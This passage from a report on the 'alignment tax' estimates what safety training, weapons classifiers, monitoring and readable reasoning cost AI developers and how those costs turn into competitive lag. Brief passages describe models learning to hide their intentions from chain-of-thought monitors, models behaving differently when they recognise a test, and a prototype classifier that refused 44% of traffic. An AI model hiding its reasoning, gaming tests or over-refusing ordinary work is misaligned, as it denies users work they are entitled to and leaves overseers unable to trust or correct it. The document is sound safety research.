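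A smaller experiment suggests slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which means the compute needed for a given result halved every 13 months. The largest of these training runs were tiny by commercial standards, and companies also have private methods and data, so the halving time is probably shorter for a leading developer.

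More recent figures suggest the opposite. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining is the first round of training, and loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed these data for METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss on OpenAI's scale fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

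The data don't justify dividing eight months by seven and concluding that *D* is now about five weeks, which would mean a 10% overhead sets a developer back less than five days. Loss can fall just because a developer spends more on training, so a steeper curve doesn't show that the same capability became cheaper at the same rate. The jump may also be a one-time catch-up rather than a new trend. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

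Loss also does not measure much of what makes a system useful. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but cannot rule out. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published a similar curve for Anthropic, makes the same point about later training, noting that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and reward.

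A better guide to the current *D* is a measure of overall capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives one, based on unusually deep access to the company. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own contribution to research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Because overall progress comes from more computing as well as better methods, Cotra infers that if AI doubled the overall pace by improving methods, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Dividing the eight-month estimate by two to three gives a *D* of roughly 2.7 to 4 months.

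That range is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret some of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found no acceleration on one of its four capability measures, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. So *D* may be four months for the kind of work developers train models to do and much longer for other tasks.

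The next table gives the lag for each estimate of *D*.

| Basis for *D* | *D* | 10% overhead | 50% overhead | Doubled cost | Tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 13 months | 55 days | 8 months | 13 months | 44 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 33 days | 5 months | 8 months | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, with cheaper hardware | 6 months | 25 days | 3.5 months | 6 months | 20 months |
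| Ho and colleagues, with Cotra's speedup | 2.7–4 months | 11–17 days | 1.6–2.3 months | 2.7–4 months | 9–13 months |

### Why a shorter lag may not help

Faster progress shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the difference in capability. A developer facing a doubled cost is always one halving behind, whether a halving takes a year or three months. If progress becomes three times as fast, a rival three months ahead might have abilities that once would have taken nine months to develop, and everyone else would have less time to respond to them.

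Fixed delays also set a developer back further when progress is faster. A safety test that takes three months because people need time to study the results will still take three months if AI improves faster. A delay of *T* months sets a developer back as much as an overhead of 2^(*T*/*D*) − 1. Three months is equivalent to an overhead of 30% if *D* is eight months, 68% if it is four, and nearly 120% if it is 2.7. A developer with cheap alignment methods but slow testing could therefore be worse off than one with a doubled cost and no delay.

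The lag may also grow over time once AI does most of the research, because the overhead then slows the search for better methods. In the simple model Cotra uses, researchers' labor and the computing for their experiments matter equally, so four times the labor only doubles the pace of discovery. If AI does all of this labor and aligned AI costs twice as much, the developer gets half as much labor for its money and discovers new methods at 71% of its rival's pace. It therefore falls about three and a half months further behind every year. With a 10% overhead, it would fall 17 days further behind every year, and with a tenfold overhead, about eight months. This lag is in addition to the one in the table.

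In practice, a developer that falls behind can copy the leaders, which limits the gap. It can learn their methods through leaks, employees who change jobs, and published research. Developers take the risk of being copied seriously. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to avoid speeding up other developers, and Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss data gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

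A developer that chooses to delay can also catch up, provided it keeps doing research in the meantime. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider an agreement under which companies stop training models beyond a certain level but keep looking for better methods. A company that left the agreement could use the methods accumulated during the pause to return quickly to something close to its old path. Waiting would therefore set each company back less, but the agreement would be more fragile, because a company that broke it or stole the methods could jump ahead just as quickly.

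### How much time might alignment need?

The lag formula starts from a known overhead, but some writers estimate the delay directly. Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project needs at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. A two-year project would then take at least one year longer, and a project of four years or more would take at least two years longer. A two-year delay is equivalent to making AI eight times as expensive if *D* is eight months, or 64 times as expensive if *D* is four months, and both are much worse than a doubled cost.

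He also meant serial time, which extra money can't easily shorten. Some of his examples still seem relevant. In them, programmers would talk at length with the AI about the likely effects of its actions before deploying it, people would approve major decisions at their own speed, and the project would stop to investigate whenever something surprising happened. Other examples fit today's methods poorly. In 2017 he expected a careful project to keep very large neural networks out of many trusted parts of the system, but today's most capable systems consist mainly of such networks. His comparisons with space probes and hospital equipment support the general claim that high reliability takes much longer, but they don't show that the figure for AI is 50% rather than 10% or 300%.

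In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers how much time would be available under four levels of political will to deal with the danger. In Plan A, a strong international agreement allows a slowdown of around ten years. In Plan B, the US government treats a national lead as a top priority, which leaves one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the government helps little, but the leading company is two to nine months ahead and is willing to spend much of that time on safety. In Plan D, the company isn't willing to do that, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

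Under Plan A, almost any overhead in the table would fit into the time available. Plan B could also accommodate a doubled cost, since a year is longer than the lag in every row except the one based on small models. Under Plan C, the answer depends on the length of the lead and on *D*. If *D* is eight months, a nine-month lead is just enough for a doubling, while a two-month lead covers an overhead of only 19%. If *D* is four months, the two-month lead covers 41%. Under Plan D, the company might not accept even the lag of a few weeks from a 10% overhead. Yudkowsky's two extra years would need Plan A or the upper end of Plan B.

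### How large are today's leads?

The leading AI companies have hardly any lead over one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. If only one of these companies paid an overhead, even 10% could be enough for it to lose its place.

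The leading company also changes over time. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI pulled ahead when its progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic caught up when its own progress did the same in late 2025. If so, a company could lose several months of lead just because a rival adopted a better training method a year late. A lag of a few weeks from a 10% overhead would be small compared with such changes, but a lag of several months from a doubled cost would not.

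The leading companies are further ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify to remove safety measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the dates on which models reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and Amazon Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American developer, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on METR's data on how long a task AI can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model scores as well as proprietary models did six to seven months earlier.

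To see what overhead each lead could cover, set the lag equal to the lead and solve for *h*, which gives 2^(lead/*D*) − 1.

| Lead over open-weight models | Length | Overhead that uses it up if *D* is 8 months | Overhead that uses it up if *D* is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days | 30% | 70% |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 46% | 114% |
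| Best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 177 days | 66% | 174% |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | 68–83% | 183–236% |

A 10% overhead causes a delay much shorter than any of these leads. The delay from a doubled cost is longer than all of them if *D* is eight months, but longer than only the shortest if *D* is four. The four-month column is probably closer to the truth, because these leads reflect recent progress, which seems to have been faster than the historical average. But a developer that used its whole lead to absorb a doubled cost would have no time left for testing or mistakes.

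The same figures give a rough idea of the lead between countries. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents Mozilla's figure as the distance between Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier. Chinese developers may have better unreleased models, so China could be closer than that. But American developers also hold models back. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that scored clearly better than GPT-6.2, and a comparison of released models leaves out that part of OpenAI's lead.

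These leads may not last. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both trends continued from September 2026, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Short trends in AI often don't continue, but a developer that plans to use its lead for alignment work can't assume it will still have that lead when the expensive part begins.

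Companies that pay the same overhead don't fall behind each other, so their margin is their lead over the first capable developer that refuses to pay. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted a doubled cost, that margin would be their three-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models. If only one of them accepted it, that company would have almost no margin, and even a 10% overhead would put it a few weeks behind the other two.

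## How large is the overhead in today's models?

Researchers have measured many parts of the overhead but never the total. Most have compared a model's test scores before and after an alignment step, or counted the extra computing a safeguard uses. The alignment step usually has a modest aim, such as getting the model to follow instructions or refuse to help with weapons.

### Early measurements

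The first measurements, made in 2021 and 2022 on models that are now several generations old, showed small losses. Developers soon learned to avoid some of these losses.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested one of the simplest alignment methods. They placed 14 invented conversations in front of each request to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, and a model that predicts text tends to continue in the same manner. To measure the overhead, they ran the same tests with and without the conversations. On two sets of Python programming problems, the conversations made small models significantly worse but made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, models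 of all sizes did slightly worse with the conversations, though changing the format of the questions made a much bigger difference.

The model had to process the conversations, 4,600 words in all, with every request. To avoid this extra processing, the researchers trained a copy of the model, which did not see the conversations, to match the predictions the original made with them. People who compared the two preferred the original only about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues concluded that this method imposes little alignment tax on large models, but cautioned that stronger methods might still impose one.

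*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports clearer losses in InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank the model's own answers. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the good answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to steer GPT-3 toward answers that the second model predicted would rank highly. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, one of common sense and one of translation from French to English.

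The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning, and the contractors liked the resulting answers just as much. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples to imitate. So a typical customer would have seen an improvement. The losses were on academic tests, which Ouyang and colleagues note poorly reflect how customers used the models.

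### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and careless alignment training can harm them much more. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) started with s1.1-32B, a public model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary language model on worked examples of reasoning. That training made the model much better at math and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful requests.

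Huang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse, using 1,000 harmful requests and one of two sets of replies. DirectRefusal replies contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain replies contain long reasoning like a reasoning model's own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests and the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

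| Model | AIME24 (math) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 (math) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but half of the harmful answers remained.

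Accuracy losses have to be converted into overheads, because a drop of 7 points doesn't mean that the same work costs 7% more. For a rough conversion, suppose a user can recognize a correct answer and keeps trying until the model gives one. If every attempt costs the same and has the same independent chance of success, s1.1-32B needs 1.58 attempts on average. It needs 1.78 after SafeChain, an overhead of 13%, and 3.08 after DirectRefusal, an overhead of 95%. These overheads are close to the 10% and the doubling that this report considers. In practice, a model may fail a hard problem every time, and then retrying can't make up the loss.

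The size of the loss is also uncertain. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the drop from 40% to 30% after SafeChain amounts to three questions. Results on GPQA differed between two other reasoning models. LIMO32B lost 8 points after SafeChain training and became no safer, with harmful answers rising from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. The SafeChain replies came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar kinds of reasoning does less damage.

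The experiment only loosely resembles what leading developers do. Huang and colleagues call their procedure simplified, and the safety training took between 10 and 15 minutes on eight chips. It came after the reasoning training and included nothing to help the model keep its reasoning ability. They based the procedure on DeepSeek's published account of its R1 model, but that account describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that aims to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. OpenAI had already found with InstructGPT that mixing in earlier training reduces the loss of ability. So the 31-point drop shows how much reasoning ability a model might lose if a developer aligns it quickly and badly, and a leading company's model would probably lose much less.

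### Attempts to reduce the loss

Other researchers have since found similar trade-offs and tried to reduce them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists remedies such as taking safety examples from an existing reasoning model or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. But in Huang's experiment the short replies did the most damage, so length alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

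Another approach restricts the changes that safety training can make to the model. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 examples of common-sense, math and coding tasks to find which directions in the model's internal calculations those tasks rely on. They then removed the part of each safety update that would disturb those directions. The loss was below 1% on most tests, but not on some math and coding tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a related method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*.

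*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) teaches a model to reason about safety, selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and then rewards the model for replies that pass verifiable checks. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance and counts any improvement as zero, so the measured tax can never be negative, even if alignment makes every model better.

Small performance losses may be hard to eliminate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the remedies it reviewed still left a slight loss. But at about 1%, lost performance is unlikely to be the main part of the overhead of careful refusal training.

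### A geometric theory of the loss

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a geometric explanation for why safety training harms some abilities more than others. At each stage of its calculations, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one particular direction makes the model safer, and that each capability, such as arithmetic, has its own direction. Alignment training shifts the point, and training methods keep the shift below some limit *B* because a large shift would change the model's behavior in general.

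If the safety direction is at right angles to the arithmetic direction, training can make the model safer without affecting arithmetic. If the two directions are partly opposed, moving straight toward safety also makes arithmetic worse.

Young's *tax rate* measures this overlap. Let *v* be an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction, and let *C* be the capability subspace, which contains every combination of the capability directions. The projection of *v* onto *C*, written *P_C v*, is like the shadow that the arrow casts on *C*. The tax rate is the square of the shadow's length:

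τ = ‖*P_C v*‖².

With a single capability at an angle α to the safety direction, this becomes τ = cos² α.

Suppose the angle is 120°. Its cosine is −0.5, so the tax rate is 0.25. A developer who uses the whole shift for safety gains *B* units of safety and loses 0.5*B* units of capability. If the developer instead cancels the movement along the capability direction, capability stays the same and safety rises by *B*√(1 − τ), or about 0.87*B*. Giving up 0.25*B* of capability raises the safety gain to 0.96*B*. The first 0.25*B* of lost capability therefore adds more than twice as much safety as the second 0.25*B*.

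| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate | Safety gain available without losing capability | Capability lost for the maximum safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% of *B* | none |
| 100° | 0.03 | 98% of *B* | 17% of *B* |
| 120° | 0.25 | 87% of *B* | 50% of *B* |
| 150° | 0.75 | 50% of *B* | 87% of *B* |
| 180° | 1 | none | 100% of *B* |

The table starts at 90° because squaring the cosine discards its sign. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a tax rate of 0.25, but at 60° moving toward safety makes the model more capable. Young says a rate of 1 means that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That is true at 180°, but the rate is also 1 at 0°, where safety and capability rise together. A developer would therefore need to know the sign as well as the tax rate before concluding that alignment reduces capability.

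#### What happens as models grow

Young divides the tax rate into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that does not. Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions of unrelated concepts can't all be at right angles. If the directions of *m* unrelated capabilities are random and the space has *d* dimensions, they add about *m*/*d* to the tax rate. Capabilities that really do overlap with safety add a fixed amount τ₀, so

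τ ≈ τ₀ + *m*/*d*.

For example, suppose τ₀ is 0.09 and the model has 200 unrelated capabilities in 4,000 dimensions. The tax rate is then about 0.14. Doubling the dimensions reduces it to about 0.115, but no model, however large, gets below 0.09. If the number of capabilities doubles as well, the rate stays at 0.14.

Young gives persuasive writing as a possible case of fixed overlap, since persuading well and manipulating both require modeling the reader's beliefs and anticipating objections. Knowledge of advanced chemistry may likewise be hard to separate from knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. To find out which capabilities have fixed overlap, Young suggests measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing size. If the tax levels off above zero, the overlap is probably fixed.

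#### What the theory assumes

The theory is so far a set of predictions. Young shows that it fits several earlier findings, including the large loss of reasoning that Huang and colleagues measured, but doesn't count this as evidence because many theories with an adjustable degree of conflict would also fit those findings.

It also depends on strong assumptions. Safety and capabilities must correspond, at least approximately, to straight directions, and the shift must be small enough that these directions don't change. The formula for larger models also assumes that unrelated concepts overlap at random. Young's results concern average behavior, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety that must withstand deliberate attacks.

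The tax rate is not a percentage of cost, so a rate of 0.25 does not mean that aligned AI costs 25% more. The theory also assumes that the safety direction is known. The evidence for such a direction comes largely from research on refusal, and a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could still pursue its own aims when nobody is checking.

### The cost of filters

The cost of safeguards that run alongside a model is easier to see. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that read requests and replies and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that it generates from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss.

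The first prototype was far too cautious. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. If it refused useful requests at the same rate, users would get only 56% as much work from the model, an overhead of 79% before counting the extra computing.

The researchers then built classifiers from a smaller model, expanded the list of harmless topics and adjusted the threshold for blocking. The improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. In tests, it blocked 95% of attempts to get forbidden information about chemical weapons, while the model alone blocked 14%.

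The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, notes that it was not statistically significant. It also depends on how much the classifiers cover. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method produced a refusal rate of about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so a chemist could face a much larger overhead than the average user.

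A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a system that used much less computing. They first tried a classifier that read each reply together with the request, which was more effective but used 50% more computing than the previous classifiers. They then had a smaller classifier screen every conversation and pass on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, this reduced the computing to 28% of what the previous classifiers used.

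The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its reply. A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier. The system used 3.5% as much computing as the previous classifiers.

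That 3.5% is a fraction of the old classifiers' cost, not the main model's. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the main model's cost, the new ones would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a consistent figure of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add a higher percentage to the cost of a smaller model.

The new system reduced refusals by about a third, less than the 87% Anthropic reports. Anthropic's figure compares the new system, which refused 0.05% of harmless queries, with the first generation, which refused 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared several versions directly, the old system refused only 0.073% of traffic.

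The fall from about 24% to about 1% in a year shows that the first measurement of a safeguard's overhead can be far higher than the eventual figure. The reduction was possible partly because few conversations touch on weapons, so a probe that uses little compute can rule out nearly all of them. A monitor that looks for any kind of misbehavior in an AI working on a long task may not be able to rule out most of the AI's activity so easily.

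A more recent figure is much higher. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training, which adds a delay on top of the extra computing.

### The cost of readable reasoning

A model is easier to monitor when it writes out its reasoning in a form that people or other AI systems can follow. Keeping the reasoning readable can add overhead, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

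OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied this cost by comparing a family of models. The largest used about a hundred times as much computing as the smallest in its initial training. OpenAI then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning on math, science and coding, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. Another AI system read the reasoning and tried to detect things such as cheating or bias.

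At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. This is probably because a larger model does more calculation for each word, so it can solve more of a problem without writing anything down. A developer who wants readable reasoning can therefore use a smaller model and let it write more, though this takes more computing. If the larger model used that extra computing to reason for longer, it would be slightly more capable than the smaller one but harder to monitor.

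OpenAI gives no single percentage for the tax, because it depends on which models a developer compares. If the large model costs *r* times as much per word and the small one has to write *w* times as many words, the overhead is

*h* = *w*/*r* − 1.

Suppose the large model costs five times as much per word as the small one. The overhead is 20% if the small model needs six times as many words, 60% if it needs eight times as many, and 100% if it needs ten times as many. OpenAI didn't include the extra time users may have to wait for an answer. It also trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

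*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, uses "monitorability tax" differently, to mean the improvement a developer gives up by not training strongly on a model's reasoning. A developer who finds cheating in that reasoning could train the model to stop producing such reasoning. A little of this training can make the model both more capable and better behaved, but too much teaches it to hide its intentions.

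This overhead may not always be necessary. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between how capable models were and how easy they were to monitor, which suggests that developers can sometimes improve one without harming the other. But training one small model on instructions produced highly readable reasoning and substantially reduced its performance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a further stage of training meant to make reasoning easier to monitor while preserving useful abilities.

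Today's measurements may not hold for long. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as OpenAI scales them up, which would tend to increase the overhead of keeping that reasoning readable.

### Could the overhead be negative?

Some alignment work makes a product better and can save more than it costs. Ouyang and colleagues tested models on tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text. GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time. Suppose an answer costs $1 to produce with either model, and finding and correcting made-up information costs another $2 each time. The average cost is then $1.82 with GPT-3 and $1.42 with InstructGPT, or 22% less. The better programming scores that Askell and colleagues found in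 large models are another small example.

The tax can also be negative in Young's geometry, since improving a capability can improve safety when their directions partly overlap. If this were typical of alignment work, nobody would need to persuade developers to do it.

The main objection is that these gains are in present helpfulness, which customers pay for, so the unaligned baseline would already have them. The remaining overhead comes mostly from preventing failures that customers rarely or never see.

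Assurance against rare failures can be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs to run about three million test tasks without a failure. At $1 per test, that costs $3 million. Testing then adds 3% to the cost if the developer sells 100 million tasks at $1 each, but doubles the cost if it sells only three million. The developer may have to repeat the tests for each new model.

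Even three million successful tests would reveal little about a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Ruling out hidden aims would require another method, such as examining the model's internal calculations, and nobody knows what it would cost to do that reliably.

Despite the objection, alignment work that makes a model useful may also contribute to assurance. None of the invented conversations that Askell and colleagues used included a refusal, yet the models often avoided helping with harmful requests, and large models did so more than small ones. An inexpensive method had thus improved behavior it didn't directly address. But the test consisted of about fifty comparisons, which is enough to show a tendency and far too few to show that failures are rare. Making a model helpful therefore probably has a negative overhead, while assurance has a positive one that is mostly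 unmeasured.

### How today's costs compare with 10% and 100%

Suppose one developer combines careful safety training, the latest classifiers and monitoring like OpenAI's. If the training makes the same work 1% more expensive, the classifiers add 1% and the monitoring adds 20%, the total overhead is 22% (1.01 × 1.21 = 1.22). With a training loss of 13%, as in the rough conversion for SafeChain, it would be 36%. These figures come from different models and may overlap, so the total is only illustrative. It would put today's overhead above 10% but well below a doubling, and these measures would still fall far short of ruling out hidden aims.

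| Alignment step or safeguard | Measured cost | Compared with 10% and 100% | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations, large models (Askell and colleagues) | Better at programming, slightly worse at word prediction | Probably below 10% | More helpful and less harmful replies |
| Human feedback (Ouyang and colleagues) | Lower scores on four academic tests, mostly recovered | No direct conversion | Answers that people prefer, with half as many inventions |
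| SafeChain training (Huang and colleagues) | 7 points of accuracy, or roughly 13% more attempts | Slightly above 10% | Harmful answers fall from 60% to 31% |
| DirectRefusal training (Huang and colleagues) | 31 points of accuracy, or roughly 95% more attempts | Close to 100% | Harmful answers fall from 60% to 1% |
| Safety training that protects other abilities (Niu and colleagues) | Under 1% on most tests | Well below 10% | Better scores on safety tests |
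| Prototype classifiers, 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | 44% of traffic refused, or roughly 79% before computing | Closer to 100% | Strong protection against misuse for weapons |
| Improved classifiers, 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | 23.7% more computing, 0.38 points more refusals | More than twice 10% | Blocks 95% of attempts in tests on chemical weapons |
| Latest classifiers, 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 1% more computing, 0.05% of traffic refused | Well below 10% | Stronger protection than the 2025 classifiers |
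| Safety monitoring, 2026 (Constantin) | About 20% more computing | Twice 10% | A better chance of noticing misbehavior |
| Smaller model with longer reasoning (OpenAI) | Extra computing that varies with the models | Could fall on either side of 10% | Reasoning that is easier to monitor |

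## Will the overhead grow, and can it be confined to the riskiest tasks?

The cost of safeguards has recently fallen for Anthropic's weapons filters and risen with OpenAI's new monitoring. Neither change helps much to predict what it will cost to align systems far more capable than today's. If the overhead rises and later falls, society has to be able to bear it at its peak, which will be higher than the average.

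### Safety tax functions

In *Safety tax functions* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the overhead as something that changes as a technology becomes more powerful. He wanted to reconcile two common descriptions of alignment: a problem to solve, after which the spending can stop, and a tax to pay forever.

Fire-resistant building materials fit the first description. Once they exist, builders can use them at little cost, even in much larger buildings than the inventors had in mind. Computer security fits the second, because each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack it. Most problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes, for example, solve the problem of noisy signals but permanently make communication slightly less efficient.

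For each level of capability *C*, let *S* be the level of safety needed to avert the danger. Cotton-Barratt measures both by the money or labor it takes to reach them, so the safety tax at that level is *S*/*C*. This is close to the overhead *h* if *C* is what an unaligned system would have cost. However, *S* and *C* are running totals that combine the cost of research with the cost of applying it.

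His graph plots the safety tax against capability, both on logarithmic scales. A constant tax of 10% is a horizontal line. For a problem that researchers solve once, the curve eventually falls toward zero, because *S* stops growing while *C* keeps growing. For an ongoing problem, the curve levels off or keeps climbing. Wherever the curve is below the 10% line, a society that has consistently spent ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability is safe.

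Cotton-Barratt expects the overhead typically to rise to a peak as a technology develops, then settle at a lower level. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because everything important about it is already known. In between, society has to pay both for precautions and for research into what they should be. He allows that the overhead could have several peaks, or never exceed its final level.

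The following invented path stays below 10%, peaks above 100% and falls again.

| Total spent on capability | Total safety spending needed | Safety tax | Safety spending needed per dollar of capability since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% | 5 cents |
| $100 billion | $8 billion | 8% | 8 cents |
| $1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 120% | $1.32 |
| $10 trillion | $3 trillion | 30% | 20 cents |
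| $100 trillion | $5 trillion | 5% | 2 cents |

Over the whole path, safety costs 5% as much as capability. A society that always spent 10% as much on safety as on capability would spend twice as much on safety as it needed to in total, but it would still fail partway through. By the time it had spent $1 trillion on capability, it would have spent $100 billion on safety, a twelfth of the amount required by that point.

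Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak height of the tax matters most for how hard it is to coordinate. If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, society should manage fairly easily, but a tax of a thousand times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination. He ranks the suddenness of the peak second, its duration third and the long-run level of the tax last.

To see why suddenness matters, suppose the industry in the table spends $500 billion a year on capability and safety together. Going from the second row to the third takes 4.2 years, compared with 1.8 years if it ignored safety. If a discovery instead delivers the same capability gain overnight, the safety work still takes 2.4 years, but the industry has to do all of it while a finished and very valuable system sits unused.

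The long-run level of overhead may deserve a higher place in his ranking. In the compounding model described earlier, a 120% overhead that lasts for three doublings of safe capital multiplies the ratio of unsafe to safe capital by 12, while a 10% overhead that lasts for 44 doublings multiplies it by 21. But society would have much longer to respond to the second loss, and a failure while the overhead is at its peak might be irreversible.

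The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept, so each level of risk has its own curve. For a well-understood danger, the curves lie close together, because being safer just means having more backups. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A society could then pay 10% without knowing whether the remaining risk was small or large. Cotton-Barratt also notes that some safety work may take a long time whatever the budget, or may have to wait until more capable systems exist. The graph shows neither constraint.

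### When would the tax on AI peak?

Four days later, Cotton-Barratt published a follow-up arguing that the peak for AI probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He was considering only existential risk, and he wasn't very confident.

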